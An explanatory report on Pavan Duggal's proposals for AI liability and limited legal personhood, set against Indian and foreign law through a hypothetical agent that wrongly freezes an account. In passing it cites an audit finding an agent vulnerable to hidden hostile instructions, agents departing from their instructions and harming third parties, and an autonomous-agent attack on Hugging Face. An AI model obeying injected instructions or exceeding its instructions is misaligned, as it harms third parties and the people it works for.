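# Pavan Duggal on liability and legal personality of AI systems

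## Who is Pavan Duggal, and what gap in the law does he say AI has opened?

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who practises at the Supreme Court of India and writes about the law of computers and the internet. Since about 2018, much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence. He repeatedly asks who should answer for harm that an AI system causes, whether the law should treat such a system as a person, and who is criminally liable when a system acting on its own does what would be a crime if a human did it. India has no dedicated AI statute, so most of what Duggal writes on these questions is proposal rather than law that Indian courts apply today.

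According to his Udemy instructor profile, Duggal joined the Bar in 1988 and heads Pavan Duggal Associates, a technology law firm in New Delhi. He founded the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub in 2018 and teaches through an online school, Cyberlaw University. His first book on AI was *Artificial Intelligence & Cyber Security Law* (2018). The closest to this report's subject is *Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law* (2024), which covers AI systems that plan and carry out several steps without a human approving each one. Duggal now criticizes the Information Technology Act 2000, India's main statute on digital matters, though he says in *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (2026) that he contributed to it.

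### His texts and the state of the record

Duggal's statements on liability lie scattered over slides, books, newspaper articles and documents that he launched at his own events. The main ones, in order:

- About 2023: slides for the SAI20 summit, a meeting of the national audit institutions of the G20 countries.
- 2024: the book *Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law*.
- 24 July 2025: ten principles for AI law, the "Duggal Doctrine", which he announced at a summit in New Delhi.
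- January 2026: the AI Accountability Framework 2026.
- March 2026: the Duggal Global Agentic AI Liability Framework (the Agentic Liability Framework, for short), on harm that AI agents cause.
- 14 May 2026: the International AI Accountability Forum in New Delhi, where he launched a charter, a compact of principles and a declaration of rights.

These sources vary in how well they show what he thinks. The slides for *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* are complete, but they list headings such as "AI crimes" and "Legal rights, duties and liabilities of AI" with no argument beneath them. The only liability point Duggal developed there is that auditors who rely on ChatGPT would themselves face the legal consequences of its mistakes. The deck is undated, but it mentions the American lawyer's ChatGPT court filing and European AI legislation still under discussion, which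 fits 2023. His signed articles are much better evidence, above all Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026), which he wrote while India was hosting an international AI summit in February.

This report relies on summaries of the 2024 book, the ten principles and the two 2026 frameworks. Some come from the Udemy profile, which is promotional. Others come from event reports in Digital Terminal, an Indian technology trade outlet. These reports repeat the organisers' language and quote no critics.

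Claims of official backing for Duggal's ten principles need particular care. According to the profile, a "New Delhi Accord" formally endorses them, with support from India's law ministry. But the Accord came out of the summit where Duggal announced the principles, which he also chaired. Digital Terminal's *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech* (2025) lists the organisers as his law firm, the AI Law Hub and another institute of his. The ministry's legislative department supported the event, but its secretary, Rajiv Mani, recommended self-regulation and minimal enabling rules in his opening address.

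Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse* (2026) gave the programme for the May 2026 forum, which was to run for one morning, from 9:00 to 12:45. Digital Terminal's later article, *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*, described the event as the founding of a permanent multilateral institution with a governing council of 21 seats, 12 of them for states of the Global South, but named no state that had joined. The charter, compact and declaration are best read as private drafts that Duggal hopes governments will take up.

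### The legal terms

Civil liability requires a person to make good a loss, usually by paying compensation, while criminal liability exposes them to punishment by the state. A person can face both for the same event. For example, a motorist who injures a cyclist may owe the cyclist compensation and also be prosecuted for dangerous driving.

Most civil claims for accidents rest on negligence, which means failing to take the care one owes another person. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, by Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, gives the example of a driver who texts, runs a red light and breaks another driver's arm. The injured driver's claim succeeds only if the evidence shows that the texting driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the crash, and that real harm followed.

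Strict liability does not depend on whether the maker was careless. If a pressure cooker bursts because of a faulty valve, the injured cook has to prove the defect and the injury, but the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care in making the cooker.

Serious crimes usually require both a harmful act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. For example, a guest who takes home someone else's umbrella commits theft if they know it isn't theirs and mean to keep it, but not if they take it by mistake.

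Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A courier company has it, so the company can own a van, sign a lease and be sued. The van does not have legal personality, no matter how sophisticated its software is.

Three roles recur in arguments about AI liability. Suppose a software firm (the developer) builds a booking agent, a travel agency (the deployer) puts it on its website, and a customer (the user) asks it for a cheap flight to Chennai. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, each of the three could plausibly blame one of the others.

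### The "accountability vacuum"

Duggal thinks the law has no good answer to that dispute. In the quotation at the top of his Udemy profile, he describes the legal status of AI agents as "entirely undefined in most global jurisdictions". He says this has created a "massive accountability vacuum" just as companies are putting agents to commercial use.

In Outlook India, Duggal explains that the Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and has no provisions on AI, machine learning or algorithmic decisions. Judges therefore have to stretch it case by case, which leaves businesses uncertain and gives injured people inconsistent results. The government has relied on voluntary guidelines in the meantime. Duggal objects that security, audits and transparency cost money, so the firms that volunteer are the ones already inclined to behave well, while the firms most likely to do harm feel no pressure.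 If a system acting on its own injures someone, and nobody can clearly pin the responsibility on the firm that built it, the business that deployed it or the person who used it, he writes that the victim "has no meaningful recourse under current law".

The legal gap is worse when an AI system crosses borders. In *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism*, Duggal imagines a model trained by engineers from one country, hosted in a second, sold by a company from a third and used by a citizen of a fourth. He argues that any remedy for that citizen is "theoretical".

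By May 2026 Duggal's claim was broader. Digital Terminal reported that, in his keynote at the New Delhi forum, he said the move to AI agents had outpaced "every existing doctrine of tort, contract, product, and criminal law" because each assumes either a human actor or a static tool. (Tort is the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.) A week later he told the news agency ANI that the Information Technology Act is "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and that India needs a dedicated law. The interview appears in Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026).

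The February version of the claim concerns a victim who cannot identify a responsible party. The May version, that no existing doctrine can handle AI agents at all, is much harder to defend once one looks at the doctrines.

### What Indian law already provides

The Indian government has taken the opposite view. Its AI governance guidelines, as summarised by SCC Online (2026), recommend using existing statutes instead of a new legislative framework. Menon and other lawyers at the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) reviewed eight such statutes to see how far they apply to AI, in a study the firm released on 27 February.

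The Consumer Protection Act 2019 has the broadest reach. Section 83 lets a consumer bring a product liability action against a manufacturer, service provider or seller. Under section 84, manufacturers are strictly liable for defects in manufacture or design, departures from specification, breach of an express warranty and inadequate instructions, so the consumer need not prove negligence. Sellers are liable only on narrower grounds, such as modifying the product or failing to take reasonable care. The consumer does not always have to choose one defendant. In *Bajaj Auto v. Yaradi Prabhat*, a case under the Act, the manufacturer, dealer, showroom and service centre were jointly liable.

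It is less clear whether any of this applies to an AI system. The Act defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which fits software awkwardly. The Supreme Court treated software as goods in *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh*, but under a state sales-tax law. Menon and colleagues found no ruling that settles the question for product liability.

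The definition of "defect" is also a problem, because it refers to a standard that a law or contract requires. Their example is an AI baby monitor that mistakes a television reporter's voice for a cue and nudges the child into another room. If no law or contract required the maker to guard against stray sounds, the monitor may not be defective under the Act.

Claimants can also sue in negligence alongside the Act, and Menezes (2026), in *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms*, lists negligence among the traditional doctrines that Indian courts have to adapt to AI. Causation is the weak point of such a claim. The injury is easy to trace to the texting driver's breach, but the booking agent's error might come from its training data, the travel agency's setup, or an ambiguous request, and the defendants hold the evidence.

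Indian courts have faced a similar problem in hospital cases. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court required the hospital to prove that it had taken due care of a patient who died, rather than requiring the family to identify which member of staff had failed. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v. Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), it held a hospital liable after an unqualified nurse's injection left a child with permanent brain damage, although a doctor was also involved. Menon and colleagues worry that courts in such cases target the most visible institution and weaken the link between liability and fault. They may be right, but the rulings still qualify Duggal's hard case, because they show that a victim who cannot identify the wrongdoer can sometimes get compensation.

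The Securities and Exchange Board of India has gone further. Its rules make the stock exchanges, depositories and other bodies it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they use, regardless of where in the supply chain an error began. Menon and colleagues think this is unfair to deployers, but it makes clear whom an investor should pursue.

The Information Technology Act has no AI provisions, as Duggal says, but three of its rules bear on the problem:

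- Under section 11, an electronic record counts as the act of the person on whose behalf someone programmed a system to send it automatically. On that footing the travel agency could hardly disown a booking confirmation by saying that software wrote it. The rule dates from an age of fixed scripts, and a court might hesitate over an agent that chose its own steps, but it is a starting point for the contracts that Duggal describes as legally undefined.
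- Under section 43A, a company that negligently fails to secure sensitive personal data owes compensation to those who lose by it.
- The Act also shields intermediaries, typically platforms that carry other people's content, from liability for that content if they meet due diligence requirements. Since February 2026 a service that fails to label AI-generated content loses the shield.

Duggal objects, correctly, that it is unsettled whether an AI company counts as an intermediary. But the intermediary rule is a defence, so a company that falls outside it faces ordinary liability. That is worse for the company and does not harm the victim.

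Indian law has a fairly clear default position on AI agents, though no statute defines their status, so "undefined" is not quite accurate. In JSA's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026), Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm, explains that Indian law does not recognise agents as legal persons, so liability for what they do generally falls on the developer or operator, subject to contract.

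Duggal does not support his claim about "most" jurisdictions with a country-by-country survey, and evidence from two commercially important ones goes against it. In the United States, Baker McKenzie (2026) finds that accountability generally falls on the people and companies behind an agent, and a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Singapore, a working group convened in 2026 by IMDA, the media and technology regulator, likewise treats agents as having no legal personality and considers how negligence and strict liability would apply to the humans around them.

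Duggal's narrower complaint still stands, and it has independent support. In *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Mohanty (2026) finds no settled framework for dividing liability among those who build and run an agent. Menon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the statutes, which tend to be written for one identifiable defendant, while an AI system may have a data supplier, a developer, an integrator and a deployer, each with a small part in the outcome. They leave out tort law, so their study doesn't show that negligence claims would also fail.

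The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, made the latest attempt to fill in the detail on 30 October 2026, when it published a liability guide for AI agents. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the guide maps existing doctrines onto systems with several vendors and sets no new standards. It is a discussion paper and does not bind courts. It also cannot supply the evidence a claimant would need, and the Consumer Protection Act does not require developers or deployers to keep detailed records of what their systems did.

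## Whom does Duggal hold responsible when an AI system causes harm?

Duggal would have the companies that build and run an AI system share responsibility for the harm it causes, with greater responsibility the more freedom they gave the system to act alone. His 2025 principles list the possible defendants but do not rank them. His 2026 proposals deal mostly with proof and record-keeping, where claimants are weakest under present Indian law, and would change lawsuits far more than the principles would.

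### The 2025 principles

Five of the ten principles in the Duggal Doctrine of July 2025 bear on liability. His instructor profile, Udemy's *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, summarises each in a line or two:

- **Algorithmic accountability:** developers and deployers answer for how their algorithms work, the data they use and the outcomes they produce.
- **Liability attribution:** the law needs a clear way to decide who is responsible for harm, whether "developer, deployer, operator, or AI system itself".
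- **Accountability by design:** developers build audit features and explanations into a system from the start, much as "privacy by design" requires for personal data.
- **Supply-chain accountability:** legal responsibility extends along the chain from developers to deployers to platforms.
- **Cross-border accountability:** countries agree on whose courts hear a dispute, sign mutual recognition agreements and set up international arbitration.

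The attribution principle calls for a rule to settle the dispute over the booking agent, when it should supply that rule itself. It lists four candidates for responsibility but doesn't rank them. The last, the AI system itself, could pay only if the law gave it legal personality and some money of its own.

The supply-chain principle doesn't settle whether each company in the chain is liable for the whole loss or only for its own share. This probably matters more to a victim than which companies are liable. If each is liable for the whole loss, the victim can sue whichever one has money and let the companies argue about shares afterwards. If each owes only its own share, the victim has to sue them all and won't recover the full loss if one is bankrupt.

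### The 2026 proposals

Digital Terminal's article on the May 2026 forum gives the fullest account of Duggal's later position, which centres on the "Duggal Doctrine of Autonomous Accountability". This doctrine, which is separate from the ten principles, holds that the more autonomy an AI system has, the more accountability falls on "those who granted it".

The article gives little argument for the rule, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Letting an agent choose its own steps is the company's decision, so under Duggal's rule the company can't escape responsibility by arguing that the agent's choices broke the link between the company and the harm. The company also saved the cost of having a person check each step, so it seems fair that it should pay for the mistakes a check would have caught.

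Duggal would also deny companies two defences. A company could not argue that "the algorithm did it", and the declaration of rights that Duggal launched at the forum includes the end of this defence among its thirty articles. A company also could not argue that nobody can explain the system's decision. Duggal would treat opacity as an aggravating factor, though the article does not specify whether that means more compensation, a fine or something else.

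The opacity rule needs more work because all large AI models are opaque to some degree, even to their developers, so the rule would count against nearly every defendant. A fairer version would distinguish a company that kept no records from one that kept full records and still can't explain why the model reacted as it did.

The New Delhi Compact, a set of principles Duggal launched the same day, places thirteen obligations on states, including one to adopt a reverse burden of proof in cases of AI harm.

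Duggal's most concrete proposal is a logging rule, the Agentic AI Black Box Recorder, which would require a tamper-proof log of an agent's complete chain of decisions. Logs of this kind usually store a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that changes to old entries can be detected. The rule would apply to agents at autonomy Level 3 and above. The logs would be kept for 24 to 84 months, and courts would accept them as primary evidence.

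Digital Terminal's article mentions a "five-level autonomy taxonomy" and a "five-tier liability stack" but defines neither, so it is unclear what counts as Level 3. Readers can't tell from the article whether a company's agent needs a log or which tier of defendant pays a victim first.

### A frozen account

Suppose an Indian lender deploys an AI agent built by a foreign developer. The agent looks for fraud and can freeze accounts without asking staff. It freezes the account of a wholesaler who has done nothing wrong. She cannot pay for a shipment, the supplier cancels, and she loses 500,000 rupees.

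She may find it easiest to seek compensation under her contract with the lender, but she has no contract with the developer. If she sues either company for negligence, the usual test applies. Her loss must also have been foreseeable, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*.

The table compares that claim with one under Duggal's rules. The right-hand column is partly a reconstruction, because Digital Terminal's article does not specify which parts of the claim the reverse burden covers.

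| Issue | Ordinary negligence | Duggal's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The freeze and the 500,000-rupee loss | The customer proves both | The customer presumably still proves both |
| Carelessness | The customer proves what the defendant did wrong | The defendant proves that it was not responsible |
| Link between the carelessness and the loss | The customer proves it | Unclear |
| "The agent acted on its own" | May support an argument that nobody could foresee the harm | No defence |
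| Nobody can explain the freeze | Makes the customer's case harder | Counts against the defendant |
| Records | Whatever the defendant happened to keep | A tamper-proof log, if the agent is at Level 3 or above |

The row on carelessness makes the biggest difference. In an ordinary claim, the wholesaler has to find out whether the developer trained the model badly, the lender set the fraud threshold too low, or an employee ignored her complaint. Other people hold the evidence, and she loses without it. With the burden reversed, the lender has to produce its test results and explain its threshold, and she wins if it cannot.

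A reverse burden is still weaker than strict liability. If the lender proves that it tested the agent properly, chose a sensible threshold and looked into her complaint within the hour, it may owe her nothing.

The log would help her, but a lender that kept it for only the minimum 24 months could delete it a year before her deadline to sue, since India's Limitation Act generally allows three years for breach of contract. The article also does not explain what determines the choice between 24 months and 84, or whether she could demand a copy.

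Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026) reports that an online meeting Duggal convened later adopted a version of the general rule aimed at foreign companies, the "Reverse Burden of Proof for Foreign AI Providers". If this version replaced the general rule, the foreign developer would have to prove that it was not responsible, but the Indian lender that switched the agent on would not.

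A reverse burden of proof also does little against a developer that has no assets in India and ignores the summons. To address this, the meeting proposed a legal assistance pact among countries of the Global South, to open for signature within twelve months, but it would not cover a developer in California.

### Who granted the autonomy?

The phrase "those who granted it" could describe three different parties in the wholesaler's case. The foreign developer built an agent that could freeze accounts. The lender turned that capability on. A fraud manager at the lender, who is the user here, may have changed the settings so that freezes no longer needed approval.

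The manager is the least troublesome of the three, since an employer is normally responsible for what its staff do at work. The problem is worse when the user is an ordinary customer. Read literally, Duggal's wording would give more responsibility to someone who clicks "always allow" on a shopping agent, because they have granted it autonomy. He probably doesn't intend this, given how much he writes about protecting victims.

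Others have started from the same idea and specified who is liable. The European think tank interface has its own five levels of agent autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the user supervises closely and remains largely liable. As autonomy rises and the user loses control, responsibility moves to the developer and others upstream. interface models this on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car can largely drive itself.

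The online meeting's text comes closer to a usable test. It would place liability on those who "derive the principal benefit and exercise principal control". In the wholesaler's case, this points to the lender, because it saves on fraud staff and can change the agent's settings or turn it off.

The test works less well if the developer sends out a faulty update overnight. The lender still benefits, but control has arguably passed to the developer. The two parts of the test can then point to different defendants, and the text has no rule for choosing between them. The damage could also extend far beyond one account. Mohanty uses retail banking to illustrate how an agent's failure can spread from individual customers to whole businesses and then to society.

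### Professionals who rely on AI

Duggal is much clearer about professionals' responsibility. His warning to auditors about ChatGPT implies that an auditor who signs off on a figure ChatGPT invented could not defend against a complaint by blaming OpenAI.

Indian courts have since taken a similar approach to lawyers. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, describes a Supreme Court decision of 2 July 2026, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. The court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because they relied on fake AI-generated precedents. It also told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on disciplinary rules for advocates who file such citations. These rules concern discipline rather than compensation, but the duty to check falls on the same person.

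In Duggal's auditor warning, the auditor is responsible because her job was to check ChatGPT's answer and she didn't. This is ordinary professional negligence reasoning. It does not really depend on the autonomy rule, because an auditor who asks ChatGPT a question grants it very little autonomy. Duggal's clearest example therefore relies on negligence, a doctrine he later called inadequate.

### Are the existing doctrines "structurally inadequate"?

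According to Digital Terminal, Duggal's May 2026 diagnosis covered the reasonable-person standard, product liability, privity of contract (the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it) and crimes that require mens rea (a guilty mind). The first three concern compensation.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disagrees with this way of thinking, which he calls "technological exceptionalism". He writes that many scholars assume AI is uniquely disruptive, point to its opacity and unpredictability, and conclude that existing liability rules are inadequate. Herbosch thinks tort law needs only targeted refinement.

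He seems to have the better argument on the reasonable-person standard. A court can ask whether a reasonable lender would have let this agent freeze accounts with no human review, without having to imagine a reasonable AI agent. Employees are also unpredictable, and nobody can inspect their reasoning, yet courts have long decided when an employer should pay for their mistakes.

Courts can also extend older legal categories to AI. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, discusses a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the results and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Schneier sees the case as the latest in a decades-old argument over whether internet companies are like phone companies, which only carry other people's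 words, or like newspapers, which are responsible for what they print.

Singapore's May 2026 paper shows where negligence becomes hard to apply. The working group that IMDA convened considered an agent that operates a computer, departs from its instructions and causes losses to third parties. The group saw problems in locating the fault, in deciding whether anyone's conduct had fallen below the required standard, and in applying remoteness, the rule that denies compensation for losses too far from what the defendant could foresee. Cases were particularly difficult when everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still caused harm in an unexpected way.

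In that case, strict liability would help the victim but Duggal's reverse burden would not, because each defendant could prove that it had been careful. His autonomy rule might mean strict liability, but Digital Terminal's article does not use the term.

*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* is more explicit. It agrees with Duggal that product liability law is inadequate for agents, and cites a safety audit of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. The audit found that OpenClaw misinterpreted what users wanted, was vulnerable to hostile instructions hidden in the material it read, and had failures that set off further failures. The paper proposes strict liability for a defined class of highly capable agents, along with mandatory logs and capital requirements like those for banks.

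Privity is a weaker example for Duggal. The wholesaler cannot sue the developer for breach of contract, but tort law exists largely for people who have no contract with whoever harmed them. Bharti and Kaur (2026), in *Enterprise Liability and Risk Governance in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle position. They accept that the assumptions behind tort law weaken when systems learn and act with little oversight, and propose adding regulatory duties to it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

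"Structurally inadequate" is therefore too strong a description of the civil law. Duggal has a better case on narrower points: claimants struggle to get evidence, model developers are hard to reach, and negligence law deals poorly with harm that nobody could foresee.

### California and the European Union

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes close to Duggal's rule against the defence that "the algorithm did it". As *Acting with AI* (2026) explains, the statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, but it bars them from blaming the system's autonomy only when that is their standalone defence.

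AB 316 does much less than Duggal's package. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault, and the claimant still has to prove her case. In California, the wholesaler's lender could not avoid liability by saying that the agent acted alone, but the wholesaler would need evidence that the lender had been careless.

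The main change in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive is that software, including AI, counts as a product, and strict liability applies if it is defective (Software Architecture Gathering, *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability*, 2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The directive also eases the burden of proof, though less than Duggal would. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Duggal's Compact, at least as Digital Terminal describes it, sets no such conditions.

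The European rule for foreign manufacturers is more practical than Duggal's. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so there is usually someone in the EU to hold liable.

But the directive would not help the wholesaler, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. As Digital Terminal describes them, Duggal's rules have no such limit, so on this point they would protect her better than the European ones.

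### The Indian government's case for lighter rules

Law ministry secretary Rajiv Mani presented the opposing view at Duggal's summit in July 2025. Digital Terminal reported that Mani considered light rules the way to stop people from misusing new technologies against nations, societies and individuals. Member of parliament Rabindra Narayan Behera told the same audience that India urgently needed AI laws.

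Mani's position became official policy for a time. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, with seven principles and recommendations in six areas. On 19 December the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and industry regulators could support the framework, and that India did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) adds that the government acknowledged risks such as bias and limited transparency, but thought the Information Technology Act and data-protection law could address many of them.

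The frozen account gives this approach some support. Nadkarni notes that in June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI from outside suppliers. The central bank could do this without waiting for parliament, but a rule about managing models does not by itself repay a customer who has lost 500,000 rupees.

In Outlook India, Duggal called the government's fear of stifling innovation reasonable, but replied that businesses invest more confidently when liability is clear. In a May 2026 interview carried by Tribune, he asked for "minimal regulation" with very clear rules. This seems hard to reconcile with the Compact's thirteen mandatory obligations for states, or with logs that a company may have to keep for seven years.

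The government has since moved closer to Duggal's view that a statute is needed. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for an AI-specific law in June 2026. In July his ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said that existing provisions had been adequate so far but that it was probably time to consider separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

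On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted it to focus on safety and deepfakes, and that he expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI risks. That expectation falls well short of a rule on who compensates a victim. The paper is late, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

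## Does Duggal think an AI system should be a legal person?

Yes, Duggal supports a limited form of legal personhood for AI. In his most recent profile on Udemy, he advocates treating AI as a "limited legal entity (analogous to corporate personhood)" so that the law can attribute liability clearly, but he rules out "equivalence with human rights". The profile gives the idea only one line, though, and reports of his detailed 2026 liability proposals do not mention it.

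### How his view has developed

The Udemy page has three undated profile texts. One gives his book count as 202 and leaves out his 2026 frameworks, so it probably dates from late 2025 or soon after. It advocates legal personality for AI systems without the comparison to companies or the disclaimer about human rights. It gives the unusual reason that AI has an "intrinsic ability to cause harm" and threatens humanity's existence. Duggal wants personality as a way to impose duties on something dangerous, whereas campaigners for AI rights usually argue that AI systems may have interests worth protecting.

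The other two texts cite a total of 203 books and refer to the May 2026 forum as upcoming, which suggests that he or his office wrote them that spring. One contains the "limited legal entity" line, and the other describes AI personality as a "functional legal construct". Duggal may have narrowed his view in the intervening months, or only worded it more carefully. In all the texts, the purpose of AI personality is to make liability clearer.

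His signed writing is more guarded. In Outlook India in February 2026, he called AI personality "central to any workable accountability framework" and complained that Indian law had not addressed it. But he did not say whether an AI system should be a legal person, and he recommended an AI statute, a cybersecurity framework and a new authority.

Digital Terminal's reports on Duggal's two May 2026 events do not mention legal personality. The declaration he launched at the forum lists rights for people, communities and nations but none for AI systems, which fits his disclaimer.

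### The argument, step by step

None of these texts sets out a full argument. The likeliest version has four steps:

1. An AI system can cause harm for which nobody can clearly identify a responsible developer, deployer or user. Duggal writes this in Outlook India.
2. Only a legal person can owe a duty or pay compensation. This step is a reconstruction, though Duggal seems to assume it when he asks whether AI systems can "bear rights, obligations, or liability".
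3. The law already creates persons for practical purposes. The comparison with companies is Duggal's, and the general point is a reconstruction.
4. A limited legal personality for AI would therefore make it clear who answers for the harm. This is the conclusion in his profile.

### Is there a human to sue?

In the frozen account case, the wholesaler can identify the lender and the developer. Her difficulty is proving her claim, and it is hard to see how making the agent a legal person would help with that.

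Sometimes, however, nobody can find the humans behind an AI agent. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026), Seán Boddy and colleagues write about agents whose principal (the person they act for) is hidden, or that have no principal. They cite a recent attack by autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar result in a July 2026 paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* summarises. She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on three kinds of agent: those that one firm builds and runs, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five doctrines fail for the third kind, because there is no one to hold responsible.

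Duggal is therefore right that a gap exists, but it is narrower than he suggests, and legal personality is a poor way to fill it. If investigators cannot trace whoever launched an agent, declaring the agent a legal person still doesn't give the court anyone to summon or a bank account to seize.

### Can the law manage without making AI a person?

Duggal seems to assume that only persons can be liable, and he is right. Solicitors Journal explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. But a person can be liable for harm caused by something that isn't a person, as when a dog bites a postman and the postman claims against the owner.

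Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that the law already attributes harm by products, objects and animals to people, though they think AI agents may fit these categories badly. A UK taskforce was more confident in its draft statement of January 2026. As CMS summarises it, the draft took the position that AI cannot itself be liable in English law, and that ordinary legal principles attribute the harm to individuals or companies. The final version appears to have come out on 7 July, and Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes it as applying existing principles to increasingly autonomous systems.

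Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, takes a similar view. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this account, software is not a legal agent just because engineers call it an agent, and Mik concludes that the software's ability to operate independently is legally irrelevant.

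One can reject AI personality without going that far. In the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper consider it simplistic to see AI as a "mere tool", but still insist that liability must ultimately attach to humans or existing legal persons.

### Companies, deities and rivers

Companies are Duggal's best evidence that the law can create a legal person when one is needed. But a company has people who can answer for it. Under India's Companies Act 2013, directors must be individuals, and at least one must spend about half the year in India. If the company ignores a court order, the court can call a director to explain.

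Indian law also treats Hindu deities as legal persons. A deity can own the land its temple stands on, while a human manager, the shebait, looks after the property and can go to court over it. Rajagopalan traces this arrangement over two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) to the company, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Each of these legal persons acts through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent, by contrast, acts in the world but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible post.

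A case about two Indian rivers shows how awkward the liability questions can become. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking, among other things, whether people who lost property in a flood could now claim damages from those officials. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

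Duggal compares an AI entity with a company, so he could reply that it should have a human representative too. That would make the analogy hold, but an ordinary company could then serve the same purpose. The lender can already put its fraud agent into a subsidiary with directors, accounts and a registered office. Duggal would need to explain what a new kind of legal person would add.

### An agent with no money

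If Indian law made the fraud agent a legal person and the wholesaler sued it and won, the agent would owe her 500,000 rupees but have no assets to pay her with. Copying company law would not solve this, because India has not required a minimum capital for private companies since 2015. Lawmakers would have to make someone fund or insure the AI entity.

Capital rules may be easy to get around. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide its activity among many of them and leave little money in each. For example, if the lender has one AI entity with 10 million rupees behind it, the wholesaler can recover her whole loss. If the lender splits the same work and capital among 100 entities with 100,000 rupees each, she can recover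 only a fifth of her loss.

Zucca also points out that many entities may run on the same model, so a faulty update could make all 100 freeze accounts on the same morning. Insurers normally use premiums from the many customers who make no claims to pay the few who do, which doesn't work if they all make claims at once. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, yet under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

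Compulsory insurance might still pay the wholesaler, at least for isolated errors, but it doesn't require the AI system to be a legal person. Indian motorists must insure against injuring other people, even though cars aren't legal persons.

Rajagopalan builds her alternative from rules of this kind, which already govern aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. She proposes six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. They are meant to ensure that a claimant can find a responsible human, that someone can pay, and that the authorities can stop the agent. She calls personality "neither necessary nor sufficient", and she seems to be right for the cases Duggal describes, since registration and insurance would achieve most of what he wants personality to achieve.

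### An extra defendant or a shield?

Duggal's comparison with companies is also hard to reconcile with his rule that those who grant autonomy carry the accountability. People form companies largely to limit their liability. If a company fails, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If the same applied to AI entities, the lender could tell the wholesaler that the agent was the liable person and the lender only its owner.

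Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, raises this objection for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He compares an AI entity to a foreign subsidiary. A firm could have the entity take risks that the firm would not take itself, then let it fail when things went wrong.

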